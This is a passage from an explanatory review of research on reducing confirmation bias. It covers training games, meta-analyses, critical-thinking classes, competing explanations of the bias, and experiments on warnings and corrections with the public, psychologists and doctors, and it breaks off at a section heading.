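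A third Sirius game, MACBETH, in which players try to prevent terrorist attacks, covered confirmation bias and attribution error. *Implicit and Explicit Training in the Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reported an earlier experiment with 703 people in which the game worked better than a video. For *Mitigation of Cognitive Bias with a Serious Game*, Dunbar, Jensen and colleagues (2017) recruited about 500 people at two universities and varied how long they played (30 or 60 minutes) and how many times (once, or twice with a week between sessions).

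Playing for longer made no difference to either bias. Playing twice helped, but only with confirmation bias. On a 28-point scale where higher means less biased, the average before training was 10.2. People who had played once scored 11.5 right afterwards, and people who had played twice scored 15.1. Eight weeks later, the two groups scored 12.4 and 14.7. People who watched the video scored 9.1, no better than the average before training. Session length may not have mattered much in Morewedge's first experiment either. Half of the players stopped after the first of three levels, and their overall bias did not fall significantly less than that of people who finished the game.

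Reductions in confirmation bias faded in Morewedge's game but lasted eight weeks in Martey's and Dunbar's, including among Dunbar's players who had played once. Together, the three games don't suggest that these reductions fade especially fast.

The video results are more consistent. In all three comparisons, the video did little or nothing to reduce confirmation bias on the day of training, although Martey's video reduced attribution error a good deal. Attribution error may be easier to explain to trainees. Players in Martey's study could sum up the remedy as considering the environment as well as the person, but some remained confused about what confirmation bias was.

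### A review of 54 trials

These games are a small part of the research on teaching people to be less biased. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. Their meta-analysis pooled 160 effect sizes from 41 of the trials. On average, trained students did better than comparison students by 0.26 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.39. An average trained student would do better than about 60% of comparison students, where 50% would mean no effect.

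Even this may be too high. The reviewers judged that every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, which here means flaws in how researchers ran or reported a trial that could distort its result. They also found some sign that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

In their abstract, Swaryandini and colleagues give representativeness as an example of a bias that seemed difficult to overcome. In a blog post about the review, *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, two members of the team wrote that confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge" through education. They said students could understand it but still looked for information that confirmed what they already believed, whereas overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. In the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), Swaryandini, who led the review, also describes overconfidence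 as relatively easy to shift.

The remarks about representativeness and confirmation bias are compatible, since both biases could have changed very little. Neither the abstract nor the post gives a separate figure for either bias. But the remarks fit poorly with the 2015 experiments, in which representativeness fell more than any other bias and confirmation bias fell by about one standard deviation on the day of training.

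Part of the gap comes from how the researchers calculated their figures. The reviewers compared trained students with untrained ones, which removes the effect of practice on the tests. Morewedge and colleagues compared people with their own earlier scores, which can overstate an effect, as the company example in the first section showed. But nobody can say how much the 2015 figures would shrink with a comparison group, or whether they would shrink equally for every bias.

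The teaching method probably matters too. The two reviewers say in their blog post that games worked better than lectures, and that students needed to make decisions and get immediate feedback on their mistakes. If confirmation bias hardly responds to explanation, as the Sirius videos suggest, then trials that relied mostly on explanation would make it look impossible to reduce, though they could still produce decent results for a bias that people can avoid once they are told about it.

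### Why the rankings disagree

The ranking of the biases also varies between studies because researchers measure them with different tasks. Martey's team scored confirmation bias by asking students to rate how important various questions were, then comparing the ratings for questions that might confirm a hypothesis with those for questions that might refute it. Heerma van Voss and colleagues used Wason's card task and a task about finding causes. The study of architects measured the bias as reluctance to change a design. The low correlations that Teovanović and Berthet found suggest that confirmation bias could rank high in one study and low in the next.

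Some tests are also noisier than others. Researchers measure this with a reliability score, which is 0 if the differences between people's scores are all noise and 1 if they contain no noise. The table compares the reliability of Morewedge's tests with that of the standard Sirius test, which MITRE tried out on more than 2,000 American adults in each phase.

| Bias | Morewedge and colleagues' tests | Standard Sirius test |
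|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | .73 to .76 | .49 to .57 |
| Attribution error | .68 to .78 | .82 to .85 |
| Bias blind spot | .76 to .82 | .71 to .76 |
| Anchoring | .52 to .62 | .54 to .59 |
| Representativeness | .86 to .93 | .55 to .66 |
| Projection | .63 to .78 | .54 to .61 |

Noise spreads out test scores, which makes effects look smaller because researchers usually divide by the spread. Suppose a course reduced confirmation bias and attribution error by the same true amount, 0.8 standard deviations. On the standard test, the measured effect would be about 0.73 for attribution error and 0.58 for confirmation bias. Readers would conclude that confirmation bias was harder to train, although the difference came only from noisier measurement.

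Differences in test reliability cannot explain why training reduced confirmation bias less than the blind spot and attribution error in Morewedge's first experiment, because those three tests were about equally reliable. They may help explain why training reduced representativeness so much in the second experiment and anchoring less, since the representativeness test was the most reliable of the six and the anchoring test was the least.

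The two confirmation-bias tests differ so much because their makers had different aims. Morewedge's team started with a large pool of questions and dropped those that correlated poorly with the rest, until each set was reasonably consistent. Gertner and colleagues kept a wider range of tasks, which correlated poorly with one another, and accepted a less consistent score. A consistent test detects a change more easily, but the change may cover less of what people mean by confirmation bias.

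Results also depend on what the training teaches. The second *Missing* game taught rules that players could use to answer many of the questions on a representativeness test. For example, two things happening together can never be more likely than either of them alone, and large samples are more reliable than small ones. Players who did badly on the practice questions got up to 16 more. If the courses in the 2025 review taught fewer such rules, or tested students on problems less like the lessons, representativeness would seem harder to reduce.

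### A whole semester of training

Nobody in the Sirius experiments described here trained for more than a couple of hours. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, tested what a semester could do. They compared 113 students in critical-thinking classes with 284 in other introductory philosophy classes at the same university. The critical-thinking classes covered five errors:

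- treating a correlation as proof of a cause;
- forgetting that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones;
- continuing with something because of money or effort already spent on it;
- ignoring what else one could do with the same resources;
- expecting luck to even out, known as the gambler's fallacy.

For each error, the teacher began with an easy case that almost everyone gets right and asked the students to commit to the rule behind it. A rhyme, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses," helped them remember the rule. For the rest of the semester they met harder cases, mixed together so that they had to work out which rule applied. When they made a mistake, the teacher reminded them of the easy case.

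The test asked how strongly a set of facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason to accept it) to 7 (very strong reason). In one question, crime in Moldova had dropped by 3% in the two years after a new law, and the conclusion was that the law had worked. The trained students' average rating fell from 4.3 to 2.7 over the semester, while the other students' hardly changed. Effect sizes for the first four errors ranged from 0.91 to 2.01. The training had no significant effect on the gambler's fallacy, which few students had committed beforehand. The test also included two reasonable arguments, to check whether the trained students had just become suspicious of everything, and the trained students' ratings of those arguments barely changed.

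Sixteen months later, on new questions, the effects on the four errors were still between 0.83 and 1.06. But only 28 of the 113 trained students took that test, and it had a single question for each error. Students had also chosen their own classes, and one of the researchers taught the critical-thinking ones. Even so, these effects are far larger and longer-lasting than usual. Bishop and colleagues estimate that successful training typically produces an effect of about 0.5, and that researchers rarely check it after more than a few weeks. They cite the 2015 videos as an exception, saying their effects were above 1 and lasted two months. The video did have an effect that large on representativeness, and it lasted three months, but its effect on confirmation bias was 0.26.

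Confirmation bias was not one of the five errors. The researchers picked rules that were simple, familiar and easy to mark, each forbidding a particular kind of inference. Confirmation bias is harder to state as such a rule, because a person can commit it even when each inference looks acceptable on its own, by applying a rule strictly to unwelcome evidence and loosely to welcome evidence.

Their example of a hard case comes close to this. They suggest that someone who fails to see that the rule about correlation applies to capital punishment may settle the question on ideological grounds instead. One could test this by asking students about laws they support and laws they oppose, and checking whether they demand equally good evidence for both. The question about Moldova cannot show that, since few of the students will have cared whether the law worked.

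## Why confirmation bias might resist correction

The training studies suggest that explaining confirmation bias to people does little to reduce it, though they don't show that it is harder to reduce than every other bias. Psychologists disagree about what causes confirmation bias. Some think that people look for supporting evidence out of a sensible habit, others that they want to protect their beliefs, and others that human reasoning evolved for winning arguments. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. A reminder might be enough for a doctor who didn't think of a second diagnosis, but it would probably do little for an architect who can't bear to hear that five years of work was a mistake. More than one explanation can be right, and some explain how people search for evidence better than how they judge it.

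### Looking for a "yes" often works

Klayman and Ha (1987) argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that in everyday conditions, the positive test strategy that misled Wason's students is often the best way to find out that one is wrong.

Their argument depends on how rare the thing in question is. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a university and 100 of them would do well there. The admissions panel uses a rule to find those 100, but only 60 of the 100 people it picks go on to do well. The panel has made 40 mistakes among the 100 people it admitted and another 40 among the 900 it rejected, because 40 of those would have done well.

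The panel could test its rule by following up someone it admitted. This is a positive test, because the rule predicts that the person will succeed, and it would expose a mistake 40% of the time. Following up someone it rejected would expose a mistake 4.4% of the time (40 out of 900), so the positive test is nine times as likely to show that the rule is wrong.

When a rule picks out about as many cases as it should, it wrongly includes about as many as it wrongly leaves out. Mistakes are therefore more common in whichever group is smaller, the cases the rule includes or the cases it excludes. If the share of cases with the property is *t*, a positive test, which checks an included case, is about (1 − *t*)/*t* times as likely to expose a mistake as a negative test, which checks an excluded one. That ratio is 9 when *t* is 10% and 99 when it is 1%. The two tests are equally good at 50%, and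 the negative test is better above that. Klayman and Ha think that most real questions concern something uncommon, such as who will develop schizophrenia.

In Wason's puzzle, the students' guesses were too narrow, so no positive test could expose the mistake. If a student had guessed "increasing order" and the true rule had been "going up in twos", only positive tests could have exposed it. Outside a laboratory, people usually can't tell which of these situations they are in. Klayman and Ha therefore distinguish testing the cases most likely to prove oneself wrong, which is good advice, from testing cases where one expects a "no", which is often less efficient.

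Positive testing also hides some of the mistakes it leads to. The panel sees the 40 students who fail, but it never sees how the people it rejected would have done. If it tightened its rule until it admitted only 50 people, all of whom did well, its record would look perfect even though it was turning away 50 others who would have succeeded. To discover this, it would have to admit people it expects to fail. Similarly, when an architect's chosen database works, nobody builds the rejected version for comparison, so experience gives the architect and the panel little reason to change.

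If this is the main cause, changing the task should help more than telling people to be more critical. Some evidence supports this. The psychologist Ryan Tweney and his colleagues gave people Wason's puzzle but labelled each set of numbers "DAX" or "MED" instead of right or wrong. DAX meant increasing order and MED meant everything else. People made even fewer negative tests than usual, but they looked for the rules behind both labels, and many more of them solved the puzzle. Concrete content also helps with the card puzzle. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, people are much more likely to check the right cases, the beer drinkers and the people under 19.

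By contrast, instructions to look for disconfirming evidence failed more often than they succeeded on puzzles like Wason's, according to a review by the psychologist Jonathan Evans that Nickerson describes. Evans concluded that people confirm because they can't think of a way to falsify, not because they want to.

Nickerson was not fully persuaded by the defence of positive testing. He pointed out that although a positive test can refute a hypothesis, people seldom choose it for that purpose, so they discover their mistakes by accident. The defence also covers only how people choose what evidence to look at, so it can't explain the results of the death-penalty experiment, in which everyone read the same two studies.

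### Beliefs people want to keep

The most obvious reason confirmation bias might resist correction is that people don't want to be wrong. Nickerson thinks the bias is so common and persistent largely because it protects beliefs that people prefer. However, people can't believe just anything they like. Nickerson draws on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who argued that people who want to reach a conclusion search their memory one-sidedly. They find real facts and rules that support the conclusion, so it seems well founded to them. This would make the bias hard to correct, because people who are asked to justify their beliefs can do so honestly.

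David Perkins and his colleagues found that people tend to give reasons for their own side of a controversial issue, but can give reasons for the other side when asked. Some psychologists take this as evidence that the problem is motivation, but it fits equally well with the idea that the other side doesn't occur to people. Some people may even think that one-sidedness is good reasoning. Jonathan Baron found that many people rated one-sided arguments above two-sided ones. Nickerson suspects that schools encourage this by asking pupils for reasons to support their opinions and never for reasons against them.

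Scientists attached to their past work are a closer parallel to the software architects. Early twentieth-century geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move. When they began to accept it, those who had published least were the most likely to do so, according to a historical study by Miriam Solomon. The physicist Robert Millikan spent ten years on experiments meant to disprove Einstein's theory that light consists of particles. The results kept supporting the theory, but Millikan insisted throughout those years that it was untenable.

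Borowa and colleagues suggested that this kind of attachment made practitioners defend their systems, but they didn't measure it, and an engineer can have good reasons for leaving a working system alone. Nickerson warns that a bias may be a by-product of avoiding a more serious error, in which case removing it could do harm.

Motive can't fully explain confirmation bias either, since Wason's students had nothing at stake in a rule about numbers. Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross complained that psychologists were too quick to see self-serving motives where ordinary limits of thought would produce the same behaviour. Nickerson thinks that motives and limits of thought both contribute, and that each can act through the other.

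Lilienfeld, Ammirati and Landfield, in *Giving Debiasing Away* (2009), discuss whether psychologists could moderate political and religious extremism by reducing confirmation bias in the general public. Two of the six barriers they list concern motive. First, people may see no benefit to themselves, so training works only if they believe their bias leads to decisions that hurt them. Holding people accountable to others for their judgements can also get them to examine evidence more carefully. Second, hatred can make the bias worse, and training in reasoning does not address it.

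If motive is the main cause of confirmation bias, warnings should work worst on the people with the most to lose, and a check by someone with no stake should work well. Discussing past failures may let people examine what they did if they expect help, but they will defend it if they expect blame.

### Reasoning as a tool for argument

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber argue that confirmation bias is what one should expect from reasoning that is working properly. By reasoning they mean consciously using reasons to reach a conclusion, as opposed to intuition. Most psychologists have assumed that the purpose of reasoning is to improve a person's own beliefs. If so, it is odd that people who reason about a conclusion they have already reached by intuition tend to justify it instead of correcting it.

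Their alternative starts with communication. People would stop listening to each other if they gained nothing from it, and speakers can often gain by misleading, so listeners have to be wary. They judge how far to trust the speaker and whether a claim fits what they already believe, which leads them to reject some true and useful claims. A speaker they don't trust can still persuade them by starting from something they accept and showing that the claim follows from it. Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly to produce such arguments and judge other people's. They allow that it has other uses, just as human feet can run but are better adapted to walking.

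Someone making a case gains little by collecting points against it, so a one-sided search for reasons is useful to them. On this account, people also search this way when they are alone but expect to defend an opinion later. The architects who explained their systems to a researcher were arguably in that position.

The theory predicts that reflecting alone will mostly give people more reasons for what they already think. Disagreement should be a better remedy, because each side looks for faults that the other has no interest in finding. According to a summary of the theory in the magazine Wilson Quarterly (2011), better arguments win out over time in groups, while people who go unchallenged tend to settle on the easiest conclusion, which is often wrong.

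Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but holds that people later used it for reflection and for decisions with serious consequences. If he is right, we can infer little from its origin about how well a doctor or an architect can learn to reflect alone.

The number puzzle is another difficulty, because choosing which numbers to try isn't obviously a way of arguing with anybody, and the positive test strategy explains the students' choices without assuming an audience. Mercier and Sperber reply that people do badly on such puzzles because the puzzles lack an argumentative setting, and that the same people argue skillfully when they have one. That would explain why the students reasoned poorly, but it is less clear that it explains their particular mistake.

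The prediction about groups holds only under some conditions. Nickerson observes that people in a heated dispute want to win, and that both sides usually claim victory. A team that has to reach one decision may do better than two opponents who can each walk away. A group that already agrees has nobody to supply the other side's reasons. The Warsaw student teams recorded in 2021, which seldom challenged a first idea, behaved much like a single person defending a view. The theory therefore implies that groups need disagreement, which putting people together won't always provide.

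### Seeing the bias in other people

These remedies won't appeal much to people who don't think they need them. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) described various biases to 1,057 people across two experiments and asked how far they and the average person in the survey showed each one, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much so). For confirmation bias, people rated themselves 4.2 on average and others 4.8, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. In both experiments, people on average rated themselves as less biased than others on every bias included.

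The first experiment also included something close to a warning. Participants were told that 70–80% of people rate themselves as better than average, and were then asked how the most accurate measures available would rate them. Most (58%) thought the measures would agree with their own ratings, and only 19% thought the measures would rate them lower.

Lilienfeld and colleagues put the bias blind spot first among the barriers to debiasing, because people who don't see themselves as biased may not listen to training. They add that nobody knows whether trainers must first convince people of their own bias. However, two findings suggest that the blind spot matters less than it seems to.

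The size of a person's bias blind spot, the tendency to see more bias in others than in oneself, is a poor guide to how biased that person is. In their second experiment, Mandel and colleagues measured six biases directly and compared each with the matching blind spot. They found a link only for the halo effect, in which one good quality influences the judgement of all the others, and there people with a larger blind spot were less biased. Confirmation bias was not among the six, so its link to the blind spot remains open, but an earlier study by Richard West and others also found generally no relation between blind spots and bias.

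The game that Martey and colleagues tested halved confirmation bias but barely changed the bias blind spot. People can apparently become less biased without first recognizing their own bias.

The blind spot may also come partly from how researchers ask about it. They tell participants that most people show a certain bias, then ask about the average person. Participants who give the average person a high score may just be repeating what they were told, which doesn't settle how biased they are themselves. This would explain why participants in the 2002 study that introduced the blind spot rated the average American as more biased than themselves, but rated their own parents about the same as themselves on nearly every bias. Mandel and colleagues conclude that if the effect comes mainly from the question, training to remove it would be wasted effort.

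To correct a biased judgement, a person must notice the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to make the adjustment, as the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued in 1994. The blind spot makes people less likely to notice the bias, and attachment to their beliefs makes them less likely to want to correct it. Confirmation bias differs most from anchoring in the third requirement, knowing the bias's direction and size.

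Suppose a manager hears a colleague guess that a project will take 10 weeks, and then estimates 12. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, describe anchoring as adjusting too little from a starting point. A manager who suspects anchoring therefore knows the direction of the error, though not its size. The estimate is probably too close to 10, so it should go up, to 13 or perhaps 15.

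Suppose a doctor who has asked only about coughing and fever is 70% sure that a patient has pneumonia. Realising that her search was one-sided doesn't tell her whether that estimate is too high or too low. Asking about a swollen leg, which can be a sign of a blood clot, might lower it to 40% if the answer is yes and raise it to 80% if the answer is no. If she thinks there is a one in four chance of a yes, these average out at 70% (0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 80), so she has no reason to change her estimate until she asks.

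Biased interpretation is a little easier to correct, since people can guess that they have been too generous to a study they agree with, though not by how much. Anchoring is harder to correct when the anchor is a first idea for a design rather than a number, because there is no clear direction in which to adjust.

The training experiments partly fit this account. Weeks after training, Morewedge's videos had a much larger effect on anchoring than on confirmation bias, while the games, which also gave practice, had nearly equal effects on both. Perhaps people need practice only when an explanation doesn't imply what to do. But the anchoring and confirmation-bias experiments had different participants, so this is only suggestive.

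### One name for several habits

Weak correlations among nine measures of confirmation bias suggest that biases in searching for, weighing and remembering evidence may be separate, although the explanations so far have treated them as one bias with a disputed cause. A remedy could therefore eliminate one of these biases and leave the others unchanged.

In a Spanish experiment published in 2025, physicians were swayed by a patient's suggestion of a serious diagnosis, and the researchers called this anchoring. Martínez and Martínez object that an anchor can work even when it means nothing, like the remark "you are the 47th patient today". A suggested disease gives the doctor a hypothesis, and if that hypothesis then guides the choice of tests and the reading of their results, the doctor is showing confirmation bias. The researchers hadn't recorded what the physicians suspected before they heard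 the suggestion, so their results can't distinguish anchoring from confirmation bias.

Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment that varies whether the first remark is meaningless or names a disease, and whether doctors write down their own hypotheses before or after it. Researchers would also look at which tests the doctors order, since ordering only tests that could support the suggested disease is a one-sided search.

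They think the choice of countermeasure should depend on whether the bias is anchoring or confirmation bias. For anchoring, they recommend fairly simple measures, such as delaying the final decision or using a second reference point. For confirmation bias, they recommend more demanding ones, such as deliberately searching for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and guided reflection, in which a doctor works through the alternative diagnoses with structured prompts or a mentor.

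This opinion article presents no new data, and its two lists overlap a good deal. It lists making doctors consider several diagnoses at the start as a remedy for anchoring, and checklists of possible diagnoses as a remedy for confirmation bias. It also cites a study in which experts on diagnostic error often disagreed about which biases a case showed. If the experts can't tell the biases apart, a hospital can hardly match remedies to them, so it might do better to choose a procedure that works against both anchoring and confirmation bias.

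Morewedge's players did improve on confirmation-bias tasks that the game hadn't taught, so either the habits overlap or the training reached something they share. However, Lilienfeld and colleagues list poor transfer to other subjects and to real life as a barrier to debiasing. They give the example of Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes but believed in vitamin C as a treatment for cancer despite overwhelming evidence against it.

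The remaining two barriers Lilienfeld and colleagues describe are that people differ, in personality and culture among other things, and that training can backfire. In experiments, people who were asked to think of many other ways an event could have turned out became more certain that the actual outcome had been inevitable. They may have found the task difficult and concluded that there weren't many alternatives. Lilienfeld and colleagues say it is unclear whether asking for many opposing views would strengthen confirmation bias in the same way.

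### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most on whether warnings and reviews of failures should help. Outside checks should help under all of them, so a successful check would not show which explanation is right. If positive testing is the main cause, reviewing failures looks less useful than one might expect, because the admissions panel already sees the students who fail. It would need to study the applicants it rejected who would have succeeded. A break in routine has the least support, since a pause alone doesn't add evidence, remove anyone's stake in the outcome or bring in someone who disagrees.

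The predictions below are inferences from each explanation.

| If the main cause is... | Warnings | Breaks in routine | Study of failures | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of positive testing | Little effect, unless they name another possibility to test | Little effect, unless the break brings in a new option | Useful if it includes good options that people rejected | Useful if the checker starts from a different hypothesis |
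| Protecting beliefs and past work | Least effect on people with most to lose | Useful only if people become less attached to the work | Useful where people can admit mistakes safely; otherwise they defend themselves | Useful if the checker has no stake |
| Reasoning that serves argument | Little effect on people thinking alone | Useful only if people meet others who disagree | Better in a group that disagrees about the cause than alone | Most useful if the checker disagrees and can argue back |
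| Not seeing the bias, or not knowing how to correct for it | People apply them to others, or don't know what to change | Little effect, because a pause doesn't show the direction of the error | Useful if the failures are people's own and show what they missed | Useful, because the checker can supply the missing evidence |
| Several separate habits | Affect only the habit they describe | May help with anchoring more than with one-sided search | Affects only the habit that caused the failure | Affect only the stage that someone checks |

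## Experiments on warnings and explanations

If people protect their beliefs, or can't see their own bias, telling them about confirmation bias should do little to reduce it. Nickerson was slightly more hopeful in his 1998 review, and thought that simply knowing about the bias might make people slower to settle important questions and more open to other opinions. Later experiments suggest that a general explanation seldom helps people who have a view to defend, but that pointing out a particular mistake they have just made can help.

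### A registered report on three remedies

*Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) reports an experiment on a question Lilienfeld and colleagues had raised about debiasing the general public. The experiment compared three treatments with a control group. One explained the bias, another used consider-the-opposite, an instruction to ask how one's own view could be wrong, and the third appealed to social norms, meaning what other people do or approve of.

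The researchers measured selective exposure (whether people chose information that agreed with them) and biased assimilation (whether they judged evidence as stronger when it agreed with them). The control group showed both biases. The social-norms message reduced selective exposure, but the researchers found little evidence that the explanation or the consider-the-opposite treatment did. None of the three treatments significantly reduced biased assimilation.

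These results carry more weight than most because the study was a registered report. Researchers normally submit a study to a journal once they know the results, and journals tend to prefer positive ones. For a registered report, they submit their question, methods and planned analyses first. Reviewers criticise the plan, and a journal that accepts it commits to publishing the findings however they turn out. Under the strictest version, nobody collects data until the plan is accepted.

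Registered reports matter most for debiasing studies that fail. Swaryandini and her fellow reviewers saw signs that disappointing studies had gone unpublished, and a registered report can't be rejected for disappointing results. The registered plan also stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked. In Peer Community In Registered Reports' *Manipulating what is believed about what is remembered*, a reviewer told researchers planning an unrelated study to leave exploratory analyses out of their plan, so that readers could see which analyses they had fixed in advance.

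A registered study can still produce a significant result by chance. This one compared three treatments with the control group on two measures, which makes six comparisons. If no treatment had any effect, and the comparisons were independent and uncorrected, at least one would be significant at the 5% level about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26). The social-norms result is therefore worth replicating before anyone builds a programme on it, and the researchers call it a promising foundation for future work. The result also doesn't show that the norms message worked better than the explanation, for the reason Gelman and Stern gave.

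If the norms result is real, the message probably changes what people choose but not how they judge it because a one-sided search is easy to repair. A reader who picks four articles for her side and one against has a score of 3, and swapping one of the four for an opposing article lowers it to 1. She can make that swap because she thinks fair-minded people read both sides, and still read the new article as harshly as she would have before, much as people in the death-penalty experiment did with the unwelcome study. The opposite result might have seemed more likely, since people can guess which way they misjudged a study more easily than what they failed to look for.

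Consider-the-opposite has been tested in other studies, but very short instructions of this kind may be too weak. *What happened and what proves you wrong*, a 2026 experiment with 293 people, found that brief advice to seek disproof did not make ratings of an innocent suspect's guilt more accurate.

### A false study about firefighters

An explanation worked better in an experiment on belief perseverance, the tendency to keep a belief after learning that its basis was false. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, asked 366 people, most of them from an online panel in the UK, whether firefighters who take risks do their jobs better than cautious ones. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (risk-takers do much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no relationship.

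Everyone then read a page and a half about a study in which risk-takers did better, with stories of two firefighters. The average rose from 4.26 to 5.55. Next, the researchers admitted that they had invented the study. The average fell only to 5.10, so the retraction undid about a third of the increase. People had probably thought up reasons why boldness might help in a fire and still believed them after the retraction.

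The researchers concentrated on the 251 people whose opinions had moved towards the false study and stayed there. They randomly assigned them to four groups:

- One read an explanation of belief perseverance, with an example from everyday life and a warning about it.
- One had to write at least three arguments that cautious firefighters do better.
- One read three such arguments that the researchers had written, and spent some time thinking about them.
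- The control group filled in an unrelated questionnaire.

The table gives each group's average opinion at each stage. The last column, calculated from those averages, shows how much of the shift remaining after the retraction was gone by the end.

| Group | People | At the start | After the false study | After the retraction | After the treatment | Remaining shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
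| Explanation of the bias | 65 | 3.97 | 5.83 | 5.32 | 4.73 | 44% |
| Writing counter-arguments | 61 | 4.01 | 5.70 | 5.33 | 4.78 | 42% |
| Reading counter-arguments | 60 | 3.99 | 5.60 | 5.40 | 3.87 | all of it |
| Unrelated questionnaire | 65 | 4.06 | 5.55 | 5.27 | 5.25 | 2% |

The explanation took less effort than writing one's own counter-arguments and worked about as well, with effect sizes of 0.44 and 0.43 compared with the control group. Reading ready-made arguments had a much larger effect size of 1.36.

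The explanation may have done better here than in the registered report partly because few people care much whether bold firefighters are good at their jobs, so participants had little reason to defend their beliefs. The message was also unusually specific. It repeated that the study was invented and so should not influence readers, which told anyone who took it seriously which way to adjust. A general warning about confirmation bias doesn't do that. The control group received no reminder that the study was false, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from learning about the bias.

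The statistics are also weaker than they look. Siebert and Siebert had calculated that they needed 276 people who showed the bias, but they checked the number and the size of the effect as the data came in, and stopped at 251. Repeated checking makes a significant result more likely to arise by chance. This hardly matters for the ready-made arguments, whose p-value was far below one in a billion. But the explanation's p-value was 0.013, against a threshold of 0.017 that allowed for three comparisons, so chance could have brought it under the threshold. A registered plan would have ruled out this flexibility about when to stop.

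Ready-made arguments moved opinion slightly below where it had started, which suggests that they persuaded people of the opposite view. They would presumably also move someone whose opinion was sound, so these results don't show that they are the best way to debias people. Whoever writes them has to know which belief is wrong, and a manager reviewing an architect's design usually doesn't. Explaining the bias takes less work, and the same explanation can be reused for other topics. ScienceUpFirst's *Enhancing misinformation correction* reports that a later trial combining the two methods was effective.

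Two earlier experiments that Siebert and Siebert review also suggest that specific messages work better. Ullrich Ecker and his colleagues warned people before they read a story that part of it might be wrong. A detailed explanation of how retracted information continues to influence people reduced that influence more than a general remark that facts are not always double-checked, but didn't eliminate it. Melissa Tully, Emily Vraga and Leticia Bode tested two tweets about reading the news. One described how personal views affect which news people choose and how they interpret it, which is close to a one-sentence warning about confirmation bias. The other gave tips for spotting fake news. Only the tips made false stories seem less credible.

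### Psychologists who already know about bias

Forensic psychologists assess people for the courts, for example to judge whether a defendant was mentally ill at the time of a crime. *Anything You Can Do, I Can Do Better*, a study of 80 forensic professionals, reports that research has found that introspection, meaning looking inward for signs of bias, doesn't reduce bias, although many people believe it does. The study also found a bias blind spot among the professionals.

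A warning may therefore fail because people who hear that they may be biased will probably examine their reasoning, find reasons that seem good to them, and decide that the warning is for others. In *Bias in bias recognition*, researchers asked people to predict how they or others would think, feel and behave in situations where an existing belief might interfere, since asking them directly how biased they were might invite flattering answers. People still saw others, but not themselves, as swayed by existing beliefs. The researchers also suspected that people who think a bias is common would see an especially large gap between themselves and others. If so, telling an audience that almost everyone has confirmation bias could make them more suspicious of their colleagues but not of themselves.

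In *Confirmatory Information Seeking Is Robust in Psychologists' Diagnostic Reasoning*, Neal, MacLean and colleagues (2024) tested 149 licensed psychologists with an average of 18 years' experience, who had presumably heard of confirmation bias. The psychologists read a case and ranked four possible diagnoses. They then chose between a piece of information that would support their leading diagnosis and one that would count against it, and 92% chose the supporting information. In a second experiment, 131 psychologists had three chances to choose, and 90%, 84% and 77% picked the supporting information.

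Klayman and Ha showed that asking for supporting information is not always a mistake. The experiment also had no group that received a warning, so it shows only that training and experience did not remove the habit. The researchers recommended a more specific measure than awareness: psychologists should write down the evidence for and against each part of their decision.

Warnings have hardly been tested in forensic mental health. Neal, Lienert and colleagues (2022), in *A General Model of Cognitive Bias in Human Judgment and Systematic Review*, found 23 studies of bias in the field. Of the 17 that tested for biases, 14 found at least partial effects. Only seven studies dealt with remedies, and six of those were at least partly about what people thought of the remedies. Three tested whether a particular method worked (training about biases, consider-the-opposite and a caution about introspection),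 and two of the three found significant effects. Three studies are too few to show whether warnings are enough.

*A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (2025) makes the firmer claim that self-awareness alone is insufficient and that experts need structured procedures from outside. It relies on cognitive scientist Itiel Dror's model of how bias enters expert work, not on a trial of warnings. Dror listed six mistaken beliefs that experts hold about bias, including that it affects only unethical or incompetent people. An expert who believes this will take a warning as an accusation and so have reason to reject it.

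### Teaching doctors about biases

Medicine has more trials. *Diagnosing Crime and Diagnosing Disease* (Lockhart and Satya-Murti, 2017) reports that research on errors in medicine and forensic science focused until about 2000 on naming biases and making people aware of them, then turned to ways of reducing them. Clinicians relied largely on checklists, while forensic scientists tried to control misleading information.

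*Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis* (Tung and Melchiorre, 2022) reviewed 17 studies with 1,530 participants, most of them medical students and trainee doctors. Eight of the studies taught people about biases, and the review counted six of these as successes. It also counted as successes four of the seven studies that taught debiasing strategies and four of the six that supplied a tool such as a checklist. On this count, explaining biases looks like the best of the three approaches.

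But the count is unreliable. Only eight of the 17 studies reported more accurate diagnoses. Four studies used two approaches at once and could be counted twice, so more accurate diagnosis can account for at most 12 successes. The reviewers' totals for the three approaches add up to 14, so at least two successes must come from studies that improved something else, such as knowledge of biases, which is a poor predictor of whether people avoid them.

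Some of the eight teaching studies also did more than explain biases. Some added checklists, and in one, Sílvia Mamede and her colleagues taught doctors the features that distinguish diseases with similar symptoms. This medical knowledge might help even a doctor who had never heard of bias. If much of the benefit came from lessons like this, the review supports teaching more medicine at least as much as it supports teaching psychology.

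Only three of the 17 studies were aimed at confirmation bias, and none measured how doctors diagnosed real patients or followed participants for long afterwards. Just 30 participants were fully qualified senior physicians. However, five of the seven studies that the reviewers rated as good were successful, compared with one of the four they rated as poor, so careless methods are unlikely to explain all the successes.

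### Labels on search results

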